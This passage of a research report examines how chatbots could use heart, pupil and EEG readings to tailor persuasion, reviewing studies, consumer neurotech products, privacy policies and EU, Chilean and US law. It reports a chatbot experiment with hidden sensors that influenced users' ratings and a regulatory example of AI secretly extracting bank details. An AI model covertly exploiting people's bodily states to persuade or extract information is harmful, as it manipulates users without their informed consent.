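where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences. For hidden sensing, d was 0.79. If the real readings account for half of the effect on ratings and individual differences vary as much as before, about 50 people would be enough. If they account for a quarter, it would take about 200. Opinions would need a larger study, because Wei and colleagues measured the effect on them less precisely.

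### What the body does during persuasion

Real readings can work better than fake ones only if the body reacts differently to arguments that work and arguments that don't. Researchers were interested in this before language models could write the arguments. In *Communication and Persuasion Technology*, van den Broek, Schut and colleagues proposed using a person's emotions and personality to guide persuasion. They would detect emotion from changes in vocal pitch and from heart rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats varies).

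Much of the later work comes from Hanne Spelt and her colleagues at Philips and Eindhoven University of Technology. Their review, *Physiology-based personalization of persuasive technology* (2022), describes closed loops that would use a person's bodily state and their reactivity, or how their body changes in response to something. Bodily state might help a persuader choose when to speak, and reactivity might help them choose what to say next.

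The group had tested reactance in *Psychophysiological Measures of Reactance to Persuasive Messages Advocating Limited Meat Consumption* (2019). Reactance is the anger and urge to resist that people feel when a message threatens their freedom to choose. A persuader with a sensor that detected it could back off before the listener rejected the message.

The researchers analysed data from 56 people who ate meat more than five times a week. Each watched a three-minute video urging them to eat less meat. Some saw a version that ordered them to become vegetarian, and others saw one that stressed the choice was theirs. Electrodes recorded their heartbeat and skin conductance, which rises with sweating.

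The bossy version made people angrier, as intended, but none of the bodily measures differed significantly between the two versions. Heart rate was 1.3 beats a minute higher during the persuasive videos than at rest, but it rose for both versions. A chatbot with these sensors might have detected that someone was trying to persuade the viewer, which would not be new information, but not which wording was causing the anger.

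More encouragingly, adding heart measures to people's earlier intentions to eat less meat raised the explained variation in their reactance from 11.2% to 20.1%. But the heart measures didn't predict reactance on their own, and the researchers selected them from several candidates using the same 56 people, so part of the gain may be due to chance. The pattern is also hard to explain, because both a faster heartbeat and a more variable one went with less reactance, although the first usually indicates arousal and the second relaxation.

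Spelt, Westerink and colleagues (2022), in *Psychophysiological Reactions to Persuasive Messages Deploying Persuasion Principles*, studied messages that use general principles of persuasion, such as pointing out that only a few items are left or citing an expert. They argue that measuring bodily reactions could help to personalise persuasion, but note that little is known about how these reactions relate to persuasion.

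The meat study makes it less likely that Wei and colleagues' chatbot was reading people accurately. It doesn't rule out that possibility, since a pattern might exist for each individual even if there is none on average, and the study involved neither pupil measurements nor a live debate. It also didn't try to adapt messages to bodily signals. Habraken's (2021) master's thesis at Eindhoven, *The Effect of Aligning Messages with the Physiologically Measured Arousal Level*, examined that kind of adaptation.

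Connecting a sensor to a chatbot is now easy. In *Establishing a real-time biomarker-to-LLM interface*, Gellisch and Burr (2025) used a small hobbyist computer to send data from a chest strap to GPT-4 every five seconds. In a demonstration, the chatbot asked one easy question and one hard one. After the hard question, heart rate rose from about 58 to 66 beats a minute, and a measure of heart rate variability associated with calm fell by half. Both changes suggest more strain.

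A second measure from the same heartbeats gave the opposite result. People often treat a high ratio of slow to fast rhythms in the heartbeat as a sign of stress, but the ratio fell from 1.30 to 0.49 after the hard question. A chatbot that relied on this ratio would have classified the person as relaxing. Gellisch and Burr warn that scientists dispute what the ratio means. Their demonstration wasn't a controlled test of stress and involved no persuasion, but it illustrates how much a chatbot's guess can depend on which measure it uses.

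### From the heart and eyes to the brain

No one appears to have run an EEG version of Wei and colleagues' experiment yet. The closest EEG studies didn't try to persuade anyone. In *Pay Attention! Designing Adaptive Agents that Monitor and Improve User Engagement* (Szafir and Mutlu, 2012), a teaching robot raised its voice or gestured when students' attention dropped, and the students remembered 43% more than a baseline group. Zhang and colleagues' image loop helped people get pictures they had asked for.

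Whether a brain sensor would improve a chatbot's persuasiveness more than a crude heart sensor depends on what caused the effect seen with the heart sensor. If the instructions or the shortage of questions caused it, it would probably reappear with an EEG headset, even a broken one, and the brain signal would not be the cause. If the heart readings caused it, the result with EEG would depend on how well a system could decode the signal during an argument.

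Brain signals need a decoding step that the heart and pupil chatbot didn't. GPT-4 Turbo received numbers with familiar names and could draw on what people have written about racing hearts and dilated pupils. It could make almost no sense of raw voltages from 64 electrodes. Software would first have to convert them into something like "engagement: 0.7", and any mistake in that conversion would carry over into the reply.

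Timing is harder with EEG too. Researchers can calculate the spread of someone's heart rate over a whole turn without knowing when they reacted, but many EEG decoders need the exact moment. In conversation nothing marks that moment, since a listener may start to disagree with a spoken argument at any word. Mihić Zidar and colleagues had this problem with the "agreement" decoder they had trained on cursor jumps. It used the signal between 200 and 650 milliseconds after a jump and was right 64% to 67% of the time for the two people they tested. When they ran it continuously, its output rose and fell all the time instead of responding only to jumps, even on the recordings it had learned from, so they didn't test it statistically in conversation.

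Workload was easier to track. The decoder's estimates rose over the ten rounds of the spelling contest for both participants in that part of the study, as the words became harder, though the trend was statistically significant for only one of them. Even this result relied on cleaning the data after the session. Mihić Zidar and colleagues combined the calibration and conversation recordings to identify and remove signals from the eyes and muscles, which a chatbot replying within seconds couldn't do in the same way.

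EEG's speed would be a clear advantage if these problems could be solved. Wei and colleagues' chatbot received one summary per turn, about six per conversation, so it could not link a reaction to a particular phrase.

But the more a persuader can learn from heart and pupil readings, the less EEG is likely to add. A good test of a brain interface would therefore give the comparison group's chatbot real heart and pupil data, as well as the person's words and voice.

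### Making the adaptation visible

Wei and colleagues propose three safeguards for chatbots with access to bodily signals. The first is an indicator that stays on whenever the chatbot has the data and shows when it uses them to adapt a reply. It should show where the data are going, for instance that the chatbot is receiving the user's heart rate, rather than an uncertain guess such as "you are anxious". A single announcement is not enough, as one participant explained after disclosure: "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Users who want more detail could open an explanation, which would avoid interrupting every reply.

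The second is a mode that doesn't use the sensors. Users should be able to switch to it mid-conversation and keep the rest of the service. Switching must remove the instructions to adapt as well as the sensor data. If those instructions are what make the chatbot more persuasive, a switch that only disconnected the sensor would reassure people while leaving much of the influence in place.

The third is an audit log of which signals were available, when the chatbot received them and which instructions were active. Outside investigators could use it to compare what the chatbot said with and without the data. The log could show that a company had used the readings without keeping them, which would avoid creating another store of intimate data. But investigators would need the readings to check whether the chatbot had interpreted them correctly.

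## Products and platforms: what is sold and what is practised

Consumers can already buy a closed-loop device driven by brain signals. The Muse S Athena, a cloth headband that costs 575 Canadian dollars, plays weather sounds while its wearer practises focusing. According to Muse, the wind and rain intensify when the sensors detect signs of a busy mind, ease as attention returns, and give way to birdsong if the calm lasts.

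The wearer wants to become calmer and can hear the headband adapting, so this loop isn't manipulative. None of the products considered here uses live brain signals to work out what would persuade the wearer to buy something or change an opinion, though a company could run such a loop without announcing it. Several of the parts it would need are on the market, mostly from different companies.

### Headbands and headphones

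The Centre for Future Generations' *Neurotech consumer market atlas* covers 271 companies that work only on technology for recording or altering activity in the nervous system. Of these, 153 make non-medical products, up from 41 in 2014. They include 52 wellness and fitness companies, 32 in gaming and virtual reality, 31 that make research tools, 27 that analyse brain data, and 11 that serve businesses, for example with neuromarketing.

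Nearly 64% of the non-medical companies rely on EEG, about 9% use electrical stimulation, and none use implants. These figures support one premise of the argument that reading is the larger risk: that reading devices will reach far more healthy people than stimulators will. However, the think tank counted companies rather than customers, and it left out firms such as Meta and Apple, whose main business is something else.

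Sales figures are harder to find. Muse reports more than 500,000 devices worldwide, 16.8 million EEG sessions and over a billion minutes of recordings. If these company figures are right, the average device has recorded about 34 sessions and 33 hours. Someone who uses phone apps for four hours a day reaches 33 hours in just over a week. If each device belonged to a different user of a platform with a billion users, the platform could record EEG from one user in 2,000.

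Headphones could change this because people already wear them for hours while they watch and listen. Neurable, a Boston company, opened preorders in October 2026 for the Neurable One, a $499 pair with 12 EEG sensors in the ear pads. *Neurable One wireless headphones have built-in brain-computer interface* (Takahashi, 2026) describes an app that shows wearers their focus, mental workload and "brain battery" in real time. Neurable's earlier headphones recorded only during sessions that the wearer started. The new ones take readings whenever someone wears them (Pero, 2026, *Neurable’s Wireless Headphones Track How Close Your Brain Is to Burnout*), although EEG cuts the battery life from 22 hours to 12.

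| Device | What it records | What it estimates | Where the recordings go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurable One | EEG around the ears | Focus, workload, calmness, wakefulness | Neurable's servers, for up to 18 months |
| Muse S Athena | EEG, blood oxygen near the brain's surface, pulse, movement | Focus, mental effort, sleep stage | Muse, which has trained an AI model on its users' EEG |
| Emotiv headsets | EEG and movement | Mental commands, performance, facial expressions | Emotiv, and other companies' apps if the user consents |

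Pero doubts that home EEG devices are reliable in real time, partly because hair weakens the signal, and thinks longer-term trends could be more useful. The decoding studies give similar grounds for caution. But a persuader might not need live readings. If months of data showed that a customer was usually worn out by four in the afternoon, a shop could send its offers then. For most people, the time of day alone might be almost as good a guide, at no cost.

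Sleep products come closer to the dream incubation that worries Farahany. The Muse S Athena tracks sleep stages, plays guided audio as its wearer falls asleep and adds quiet sounds during deep sleep. Muse offers these features to help people sleep, and said in 2025 that nearly half of its Muse S customers came to it for that reason. A marketer who wanted to try dream incubation would need different audio and access to the app, but probably not a new device.

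More products are likely to include these sensors. In April 2026, Neurable announced that it would license its technology to other makers of wearable devices. The gaming brand HyperX had shown a headset with Neurable's sensors in January, though SoundGuys reported that it was still a prototype with no price or release date.

Software that adapts to the readings has been slower to arrive. Games for Health Europe's *Neuroadaptive Games*, a talk from 2026, attributes this to fragile hardware, poor signals outside the laboratory and software that could only analyse recordings afterwards. The speaker's company planned to launch a kit that year with a gel-free 24-channel EEG patch and three ready-made decoders that it calls universal. In one demonstration game, a player's measured focus affects their magical powers. The company also advertises the kit for training AI systems on brain data, the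 use that could teach a chatbot to flatter. Its list of principles includes avoiding "manipulative optimization".

### Who receives the recordings

*Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) reviewed the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies that sold brain-sensing or brain-stimulating products online. The review was for the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data.

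| What the review found | Companies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Appears to have access to customers' neural data, without meaningful limits | 29 |
| Mentions neural data explicitly | 13 |
| May share personal information with third parties in some circumstances | 20 |
| Rules out sharing | 1 |
| Implies that it sells data | 2 |
| States that it does not sell data | 4 |
| Lets customers withdraw consent in some circumstances | 16 |
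| Gives customers an explicit right to delete data | 14 |
| Mentions encryption | 6 |

Eight of the companies had policies that covered only their websites, so customers could not find out before buying what would happen to their recordings. Genser and colleagues also conclude that 29 companies could pass data to third parties, but nine of those had unclear policies. Another count covers 24 companies that didn't mention selling data, so their policies don't show whether they sold it. Genser and colleagues make no claims about the companies' intentions. Their counts are good evidence that customers had little written protection in 2024, but not that anyone was misusing brain data.

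Better wording on sharing in privacy policies would also not stop companies from using brain readings for persuasion. The review covered access to information, data collection, sharing, user rights and security. A company could do well on all five and still use the readings to influence its own customers. For example, its app could estimate on the phone that a user is tired, show a subscription offer, and delete the estimate a second later, without selling, sharing or storing any brain data.

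In its *Privacy Policy* (2024), which covers its devices and apps, Neurable says it may personalise its marketing messages but promises not to use brainwave or focus data to do so. It also collects raw EEG only from people who opt in. This protection matters less here, because a persuasive chatbot would have more use for focus scores, which Neurable collects as part of the service, than for raw voltages.

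The promise covers Neurable's own marketing. Other developers can build its technology into games and apps, and Neurable's website *Privacy Policy* (2026) requires them to have their own written policies. The policy also commits Neurable not to identify the people whose brain recordings it pools to train its models. In an undated statement, Neurable said it does not sell brain data and presented this as part of a business model in which it didn't make devices. It now makes its own headphones, which doesn't break the promise but shows how quickly a young company's business model can change.

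Emotiv's *Privacy Policy* (2025) does not count EEG on its own as personal information, because it "does not and cannot identify you". It treats estimates derived from EEG, such as performance scores, the same way. Emotiv receives the EEG whenever a logged-in user runs any app built on its platform, although some apps let users opt out if they accept a restricted service. Another company's app can receive a copy without the user's name if the user explicitly agrees.

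Relying on anonymity has two problems. First, EEG may identify people. The Centre for Future Generations lists identity checks based on a person's "unique brain-signature" among the uses businesses have found for these devices. Second, a persuader doesn't need to know who someone is. A game that receives a live engagement score can change what it shows the player without learning the player's name.

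Third-party software for Emotiv headsets already measures more than focus. BrainsConnected, an industry news site, reports that a product called Emotional Heatmapping now runs on Emotiv's portable devices. A customer might reasonably let such an app read their EEG to see a map of their own emotions without expecting it to also choose advertisements.

In *How we keep your data safe*, Shure (2025) writes that the earbud company NextSense keeps data sharing off by default and will not sell, share or use people's data without their explicit consent. But consent to "use" can cover things people don't expect, as in the experiment with hidden heart and pupil sensors.

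### Advertising based on other people's brains

Advertisers use brain recordings, but usually in the open-loop form described earlier, testing advertisements on a panel of volunteers before the public sees them. The science journalist Michael Nolan wrote in Undark in 2023 that companies had been doing this since the early 1990s, but so far only in controlled research settings.

Wearable sensors could make the panels larger and the test settings more natural. iMotions, which provides software for research on human behaviour, offers a research version of Neurable's earlier headphones for recording EEG in everyday settings. A company could use them to test advertisements on people at home, though the advertisements would still not adapt to each person's brain signals in real time.

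In "neuro-contextual advertising", the advertising company Seedtag uses AI to analyse an article or video for its subject, emotional tone and likely purpose, and then places an advertisement that fits. It might put a calm holiday advertisement beside a gentle travel story, for instance. Despite the name, the system does not measure the reader's brain activity or adapt to it in real time.

The "neuro" comes partly from a study that Seedtag ran with Moran Cerf of Columbia University. They recorded people's EEG while showing them advertisements placed in three ways: without regard to the page, by the page's general topic, or by Seedtag's method. Seedtag claims in *How Neuromarketing Is Redefining Ad Relevance Today* that its method produced up to 3.5 times the "neural engagement" of placement that ignored the page, and a 26% stronger emotional response than placement by topic.

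These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and "up to" means 3.5 is the best case. They measure brain activity, not sales or opinions. Seedtag bases its engagement figure on "cross-brain correlation", which resembles the synchrony that was higher among people who resisted the healthy-eating appeal, so a higher figure may not mean more persuasion.

Still, the method is a form of state tailoring. Someone who has just read three articles about burglaries is probably more worried than someone reading about gardening, and a company that sells alarms can act on that without any sensor. The estimate is crude because readers differ, but the company can make it for everyone who visits the page.

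### Emotional targeting from posts and voices

Platforms can also infer emotions from what people do and say. In 2017, The Australian newspaper revealed the leaked Facebook document mentioned earlier, on detecting when teenagers needed a "confidence boost". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements.

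The document and the reply are compatible, since a company can detect a feeling without letting advertisers act on it. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Facebook targeted insecure teenagers, but better evidence that some of its staff thought advertisers would be interested in a measure of teenagers' feelings. These staff also thought they could produce it from activity on the platform, without a sensor.

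A more recent sign of interest is a patent from Meta. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) describes a device that records what someone says, transcribes it and uses an AI program to analyse the speaker's tone, pace, pauses and breathing. Companies patent many things they never build, so the patent isn't evidence that Meta targets people by their tone of voice.

If a company did build such a device, it would weaken the case for adding EEG, because a microphone can pick up breathing, a bodily signal, without a headset. A sigh before an answer may reveal most of what EEG could detect about a person's mood. The companion apps used no bodily signal and relied only on the user typing a goodbye.

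Ordinary data are already useful for marketing, even to Emotiv, which makes EEG headsets. The company uses cookies to collect information about how people use its website, and may share it with advertising partners so that visitors see more relevant Emotiv advertisements elsewhere.

### Would a headset pay for itself?

The charity example allows a rough estimate of what a headset is worth to a platform. In that example, adding EEG to behavioural data raised the share of people who donate from 10.5% to 10.8%, a relative gain of about 2.9%. If brain signals raised advertising revenue by the same proportion, a platform that earned $200 a year from advertising to one person would earn about $6 more a year with the headset. At the Neurable One's price, the headset would take 87 years to pay for itself.

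The result depends mainly on how much the platform already knows and on who buys the headphones.

| Situation | Extra revenue per year | Cost to the platform | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform gives away headsets, and behaviour is informative | $6 | $499 | 87 |
| Platform gives away headsets, and behaviour reveals little | $19 | $499 | 26 |
| Platform adds $15 of sensors to headphones people buy anyway | $6 | $15 | 2.6 |

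The second row uses the earlier case of someone who scrolls in silence, where EEG raised the decoder's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.7. The revenue and the $15 are invented, and the calculation ignores the cost of software and of angry customers. The calculation suggests that no platform would give away brain sensors just to sell more advertising. But if people buy headphones with sensors for other reasons, even a small advantage could be worth having.

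Brain signals might also help platforms tell whether people noticed an advertisement, which is hard to know from clicks because most people who see one never click on it. Nolan points out that some EEG signals show when a person has seen something striking or started to pay attention to something new. But he expects a bad result if companies optimise for these signals, because they resemble reflexes more than interest. A flashing banner would score well, and users would face "a bombardment of weapons-grade annoyance" and might take the headset off.

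A panel of paid volunteers, like the one in the earlier example of a chatbot trained on brain signals, could be a better investment than a headset for every user. A platform could also use the panel's responses to train a model that chooses advertisements for everybody. At retail prices, 10,000 pairs of Neurable One headphones would cost about $5 million. By comparison, according to Nolan, Meta paid nearly $1 billion in 2019 for CTRL-Labs, whose wristband picks up nerve signals to let people control a computer with their hands. The panel's benefit would be limited because brain activity is only weakly linked to a message's success, but the cost per person influenced would be tiny.

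Neither EEG companies like Muse nor social media platforms have all the data needed to learn which brain responses come before a purchase. Muse has a billion minutes of EEG, but much of it presumably comes from people who were asleep or meditating, and it wouldn't show how they reacted to an advertisement. Social media platforms have records of which advertisements people saw and what they did next, but not of their brain activity. Someone would have to collect both kinds of data from the same people.

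Device makers have a good reason not to let a platform do this. People buy these products to sleep or concentrate better, and few would keep wearing a headband they suspected was being used to sell to them. But the Centre for Future Generations finds that investment in the industry far exceeds revenue, so some companies may run short of money and look for other income or a buyer. Platforms have bought such companies before. Meta bought CTRL-Labs, and Snap bought NextMind, which made an EEG headset that let users press virtual buttons by concentrating on them. Both companies' products were for giving commands, not for monitoring emotions.

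If a company is sold, its customers' brain recordings could go to the buyer. Twelve of the 30 companies in the 2024 review told customers that their data might pass to a new owner in a merger or sale, and the other 18 did not mention it. Emotiv promises that a buyer may use customers' personal information only as Emotiv's current policy allows. But Emotiv does not count EEG on its own as personal information, so it is unclear whether that promise covers the brain recordings.

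## Laws and official guidance: whether they reach the use of brain data to persuade

A law can limit persuasion based on brain data by restricting the collection of brain signals, the inference of emotions from them, or the use of those inferences to influence someone. Most of the new laws on brain data deal with collection. Laws against manipulation are usually broader, but a company breaks them only if its influence causes enough harm or distortion.

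Suppose a headset maker calculates an arousal score from a customer's EEG every few seconds and sends it to a clothing shop's chatbot. The chatbot waits until the score rises, then offers a €90 jacket at a discount that ends in ten minutes. The customer once clicked "agree" on a long policy that mentions personalisation and partner companies. Would any of this be illegal?

### Collecting and sharing brain data

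Emotiv's position that EEG on its own is not personal information would be hard to defend in the European Union. *TechDispatch on Neurodata* (2024), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, cites evidence that brain recordings can identify individuals and concludes that they are personal data. It also treats inferences drawn directly from the recordings, such as emotional cues or preferences, as neural data, which would include the arousal score.

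The EDPS adds that brain data often belong to the "special categories" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Companies may process these only under narrow exceptions. One is explicit consent, which must be specific and informed, so a click to accept a long policy would probably not qualify. It might be enough if the headset maker asked separately whether it could send arousal scores to shops to help them time their offers, and the customer said yes.

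The headset maker could also argue that the score is not in a special category. The GDPR gives biometric data this status only when a company uses them to identify someone, and the shop only wants to know whether the customer is excited. The argument would be weaker if the scores revealed something about the customer's health. The EDPS paper is guidance, so a court could disagree with it.

Chile has gone further than the EU. In 2021, it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In August 2023, its Supreme Court ruled against Emotiv in a case brought by Guido Girardi, a doctor and former senator. *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes the case. José M. Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wrote the article, contributed to a brief supporting Girardi.

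Girardi had bought an Emotiv headset and chosen the free licence, which gave him no access to his own recordings. The privacy policy he accepted let the company keep the data and share them with third parties for purposes he had not specifically approved. The court sided with him and ordered Emotiv to delete his data.

The judgment suggests that clicking "agree" would not protect the headset maker in Chile. But Chilean judgments formally bind only the parties to a case, and this one concerned what Emotiv kept and shared, not whether anyone had used the recordings to influence Girardi. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024), in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, conclude that the solution is "neurorights", a proposed set of human rights for the brain and mind that go beyond data protection.

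Several US states have added neural data to existing privacy laws. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four of these laws, which differ mainly in what they count as neural data. Some cover only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), while others include the peripheral nerves that connect it to the rest of the body. Vermont and Delaware passed laws in 2026.

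| State | In force from | What it covers | Effect on the jacket case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Central and peripheral signals, if used to identify people | Probably none, because the score isn't used for identification |
| California | January 2025 | Central and peripheral signals, but not inferences from non-neural information | The customer can ask the company to limit its use of the data |
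| Montana | October 2025 | Central and peripheral signals, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation | Perhaps none, because the duties may apply only to companies that handle genetic data |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central signals only | The company needs consent, and accepting broad terms doesn't count |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Neural data, and some inferences from other data | The company needs consent and can sell the data only if strictly necessary for the product |
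| Vermont | January 2028 | Central signals only | The company needs consent, and the use must fit the purpose of collection |

Vermont's law comes closest to restricting the shop's use of the score. According to the law firm Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), a company needs consent and may use neural data only as "reasonably necessary" for the purposes it collected them for. A company that records EEG to help people meditate could not use the data for advertising merely because customers had agreed to the recording. It would also need separate consent to sell the data.

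Cooley points out that a company might get around this by telling customers from the start that one purpose of the headset is to personalise shopping, then arguing that sending scores to a shop is necessary for that purpose. Vermont's definition of a sale also excludes transfers to affiliates and transfers in a merger. A platform that bought a headset maker could therefore get the recordings without the consent needed for a sale, though it would still have to respect the limits on their use.

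The law may also not cover most headset makers. It applies to companies that handle sensitive data from at least 3,000 Vermont consumers or meet one of two other size tests, which Cooley calls a low bar. But Vermont has only about 0.2% of the US population, so even if all of the roughly 500,000 devices that Muse reports worldwide were in the United States, Vermont's share would be about 1,000.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Until July 2029, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation if it can be corrected. Companies must also assess the risks and benefits in writing before they process neural data, and the attorney general can demand to see the assessment.

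State definitions that focus on the nervous system leave out some of the most relevant technology. Connecticut's and Vermont's would not cover the chatbot with hidden heart and pupil sensors, because it used no brain signals, and Montana's explicitly excludes pupil dilation.

Delaware's law partly addresses this problem. According to Delaware News, the state's news service, the law treats inferences from other data as sensitive when a company uses them to "reveal or identify" a sensitive category. A shop that used typing patterns to infer that a customer had depression would probably need consent, because mental health is a sensitive category, but it might not need consent if it inferred only that the customer was excited.

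California considered stricter rules. One bill, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 44 (Umberg)* (2025), would require companies to use brain-interface data only for the purpose for which they collected it and to delete it afterwards. In September 2026, the governor vetoed a broader ban on selling and sharing sensitive data. Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* reports that he called the categorical ban "a step too far".

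### Inferring emotion

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. California adopted a similar rule for employers, AB 1883, in September 2026. According to the trade publication HR Dive, it stops them from using AI tools to monitor an individual worker's emotional state or collect neural data, except for safety. Neither rule applies to the jacket chatbot, because its user is shopping.

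The EDPS and the board of national privacy regulators had asked EU legislators for a broader ban, covering almost all use of AI to infer people's emotions, with exceptions for uses such as health and research. The EDPS also notes that the scientific validity of emotion recognition is unproven, which fits the poor results of decoders on new people and new clips. But poor accuracy is a better argument against using these systems to judge employees than against using them to sell products, because a worker can lose a job over one wrong reading, while a shop can make money from a decoder that is often wrong.

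Outside work and education, the AI Act does not ban emotion-recognition systems and relies mostly on disclosure. A company that uses such a system must inform the people exposed to it, a duty scheduled to apply from August 2026. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk and therefore requires testing, documentation and human oversight.

It is unclear whether an arousal score counts as emotion recognition under the Act. Its introductory text gives excitement and amusement as examples of emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. High arousal can result from excitement, fear or climbing stairs. A headset maker might call its product an "energy score" and say that it measures a physical state, but this argument would be less convincing if a shop used the score to detect enthusiasm for a jacket.

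Elizalde Carranza explains in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* that the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, without any learning, reasoning or modelling. The engagement index described earlier is a fixed formula of this kind. The headset's software might therefore fall outside the Act if considered alone, but the chatbot that interprets the score would still be an AI system.

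Even if the duty applies, the shop only has to tell its customers about the system. In the hidden-sensor experiment, telling people about the sensors did not clearly protect their opinions, so the experiment gives little reason to rely on disclosure alone.

### Using the inference to influence

The AI Act also prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines on how to interpret it. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that these guidelines are not binding.

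The Act's introductory text mentions "machine-brain interfaces" as something that could make manipulation easier by giving a system more control over what people see and hear. The guidelines give the example of a game that players control with a brain-sensing headset, in which AI secretly trains them to reveal sensitive information such as bank details. That example involves extracting information from people rather than persuading them to buy something.

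The jacket offer is not subliminal in the ordinary sense. The guidelines' examples include sounds and images that people can't consciously notice, whereas the customer can read the offer and only the reason for its timing is hidden. A regulator could call this purposefully manipulative, particularly if the shop had tested its discounts to find out when people were least likely to think them over. Under the guidelines, however, personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative.

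The harm requirement is a bigger obstacle. Spending €90 on an unnecessary jacket is unlikely to count as significant harm. The result might be different if the chatbot repeatedly targeted someone with a shopping addiction until they were in debt. A separate ban in the Act covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty, but it also requires significant harm.

The Act allows for harm to a group, so a regulator might add up many small losses. If a million people receive the offer and EEG raises the share who buy from 10.5% to 10.8%, as in the charity example, the shop sells 3,000 extra jackets, worth €270,000. About one in 36 of the 108,000 buyers would have bought because of the brain signal, but nobody could tell which buyers those were. Proving harm would be difficult without a comparison group or the kind of audit log that Wei and colleagues propose.

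Sposini (2024) argues in *Impact of New Technologies on Economic Behavior and Consumer Freedom of Choice* that neuromarketing falls under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The directive prohibits practices that go against professional diligence and materially distort an average consumer's decisions. It also prohibits "aggressive" practices, including undue influence that considerably restricts someone's freedom of choice. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, neither rule requires serious harm, so the jacket offer is more likely to break the directive than the ban.

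Still, as Sposini acknowledges, emotional pressure that does not considerably affect a consumer's choice remains legal. The average-consumer test also fits poorly with persuasion tailored to a person's current state, which can be timed for a moment when a normally careful person is being careless. Sposini discusses a definition that would help, under which someone can be vulnerable in one situation and not in another.

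Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, prohibits online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of data, even with their consent. If the arousal score belongs to a special category, a marketplace could not use it to target paid advertisements. But the rule would not cover a shop that promotes its own jackets on its own website.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, written by Antonopoulos in November 2026, says that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices involving neural data, but must apply its tests case by case. A broken promise is probably the easiest case to prove. If Neurable broke its promise about marketing, for example, that could count as deception. A company that made no promises would be harder to pursue.

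The Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act (MIND Act), which three senators introduced in September 2025, would require the FTC to review how the law should protect data from neurotechnology. Passing it would not itself ban the jacket chatbot. Another proposal, the SECURE Data Act, could weaken existing protections. The privacy group EPIC warns in *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) that it would prevent states from adopting stronger privacy rules of their own.

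International guidance covers more kinds of influence but has no legal force. In November 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for clearer information about products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction, and it also covers marketing to people in their dreams, the practice that troubles Farahany. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) notes that the recommendation emphasises informed consent, which may protect people poorly when they can't understand or control what a company infers about them. Governments can model their own laws on the recommendation, but the customer could not sue the shop for ignoring it.

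### What should the law restrict?

Ienca and Farahany think that laws on neural data focus too much on the raw recordings. In Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, they warn that companies can combine brain signals with other digital data to infer someone's mental health or political allegiance, then sell those inferences or use them to manipulate the person. Farahany says she now worries less about data leaving the device than about "what happens on the device". This is partly why she favours the duties of loyalty described earlier, which would apply even if the headset maker ran the shopping chatbot itself and shared no data.

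Solove (2026) argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that neural-data laws are necessary but far from sufficient, because so much other data also reveals what people think and feel. Victory argues that it makes little sense to protect an emotional state inferred from EEG but not the same state inferred from heart rate, breathing and speech.

Inferences are hard to regulate in practice because almost any data can support one. A music service that suggests a sad song has arguably inferred a mood. If every such guess required consent, people would get so many requests that they would stop reading them, as many already have with cookie notices. Regulators would also have to find inferences that may exist for only a second inside a model and that nobody labels as an emotion.

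Muñoz would regulate brain data according to their use, partly to avoid burdening researchers. Under such a rule, the headset maker could use an arousal score to guide meditation but might not be allowed to pass it to a shop. This would address the concern about persuasion more directly, but a regulator would have to see how the software used the score. The same score can also be used to help and to sell at once, as when a meditation app detects that its user is stressed and recommends its own premium course.

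Elizalde Carranza argues that new neurorights may be unnecessary, because the AI Act already covers the AI that makes brain data useful and may reduce many of the risks. He adds that the Neurorights Foundation has removed a statement calling for new human rights from its website. But the Act protects people only in the EU, and its rules could still allow much of what the jacket chatbot does. Its ban on employers reading workers' emotions wouldn't necessarily apply to a shop reading a customer's.

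New rights might not close that gap either. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises a right to protection from unauthorised "manipulation of an individual's brain activity", but provides no penalties or means of enforcement. The wording is also hard to apply to persuasion. Every advertisement people notice changes their brain activity, so a broad reading would cover all advertising, while a narrow one might cover only brain stimulation. A constitutional right helped Girardi win in court, but he had a clear complaint about the storage and sharing of his data.

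Rosenberg proposes the most direct solution. In an article for CEPA, a think tank, he argues that regulators should at least ban AI systems from using real-time human feedback, including verbal and emotional reactions, to persuade people. This ban would make the jacket chatbot illegal even if the customer had consented and suffered no harm, and whether the arousal score came from EEG, a watch or a camera.

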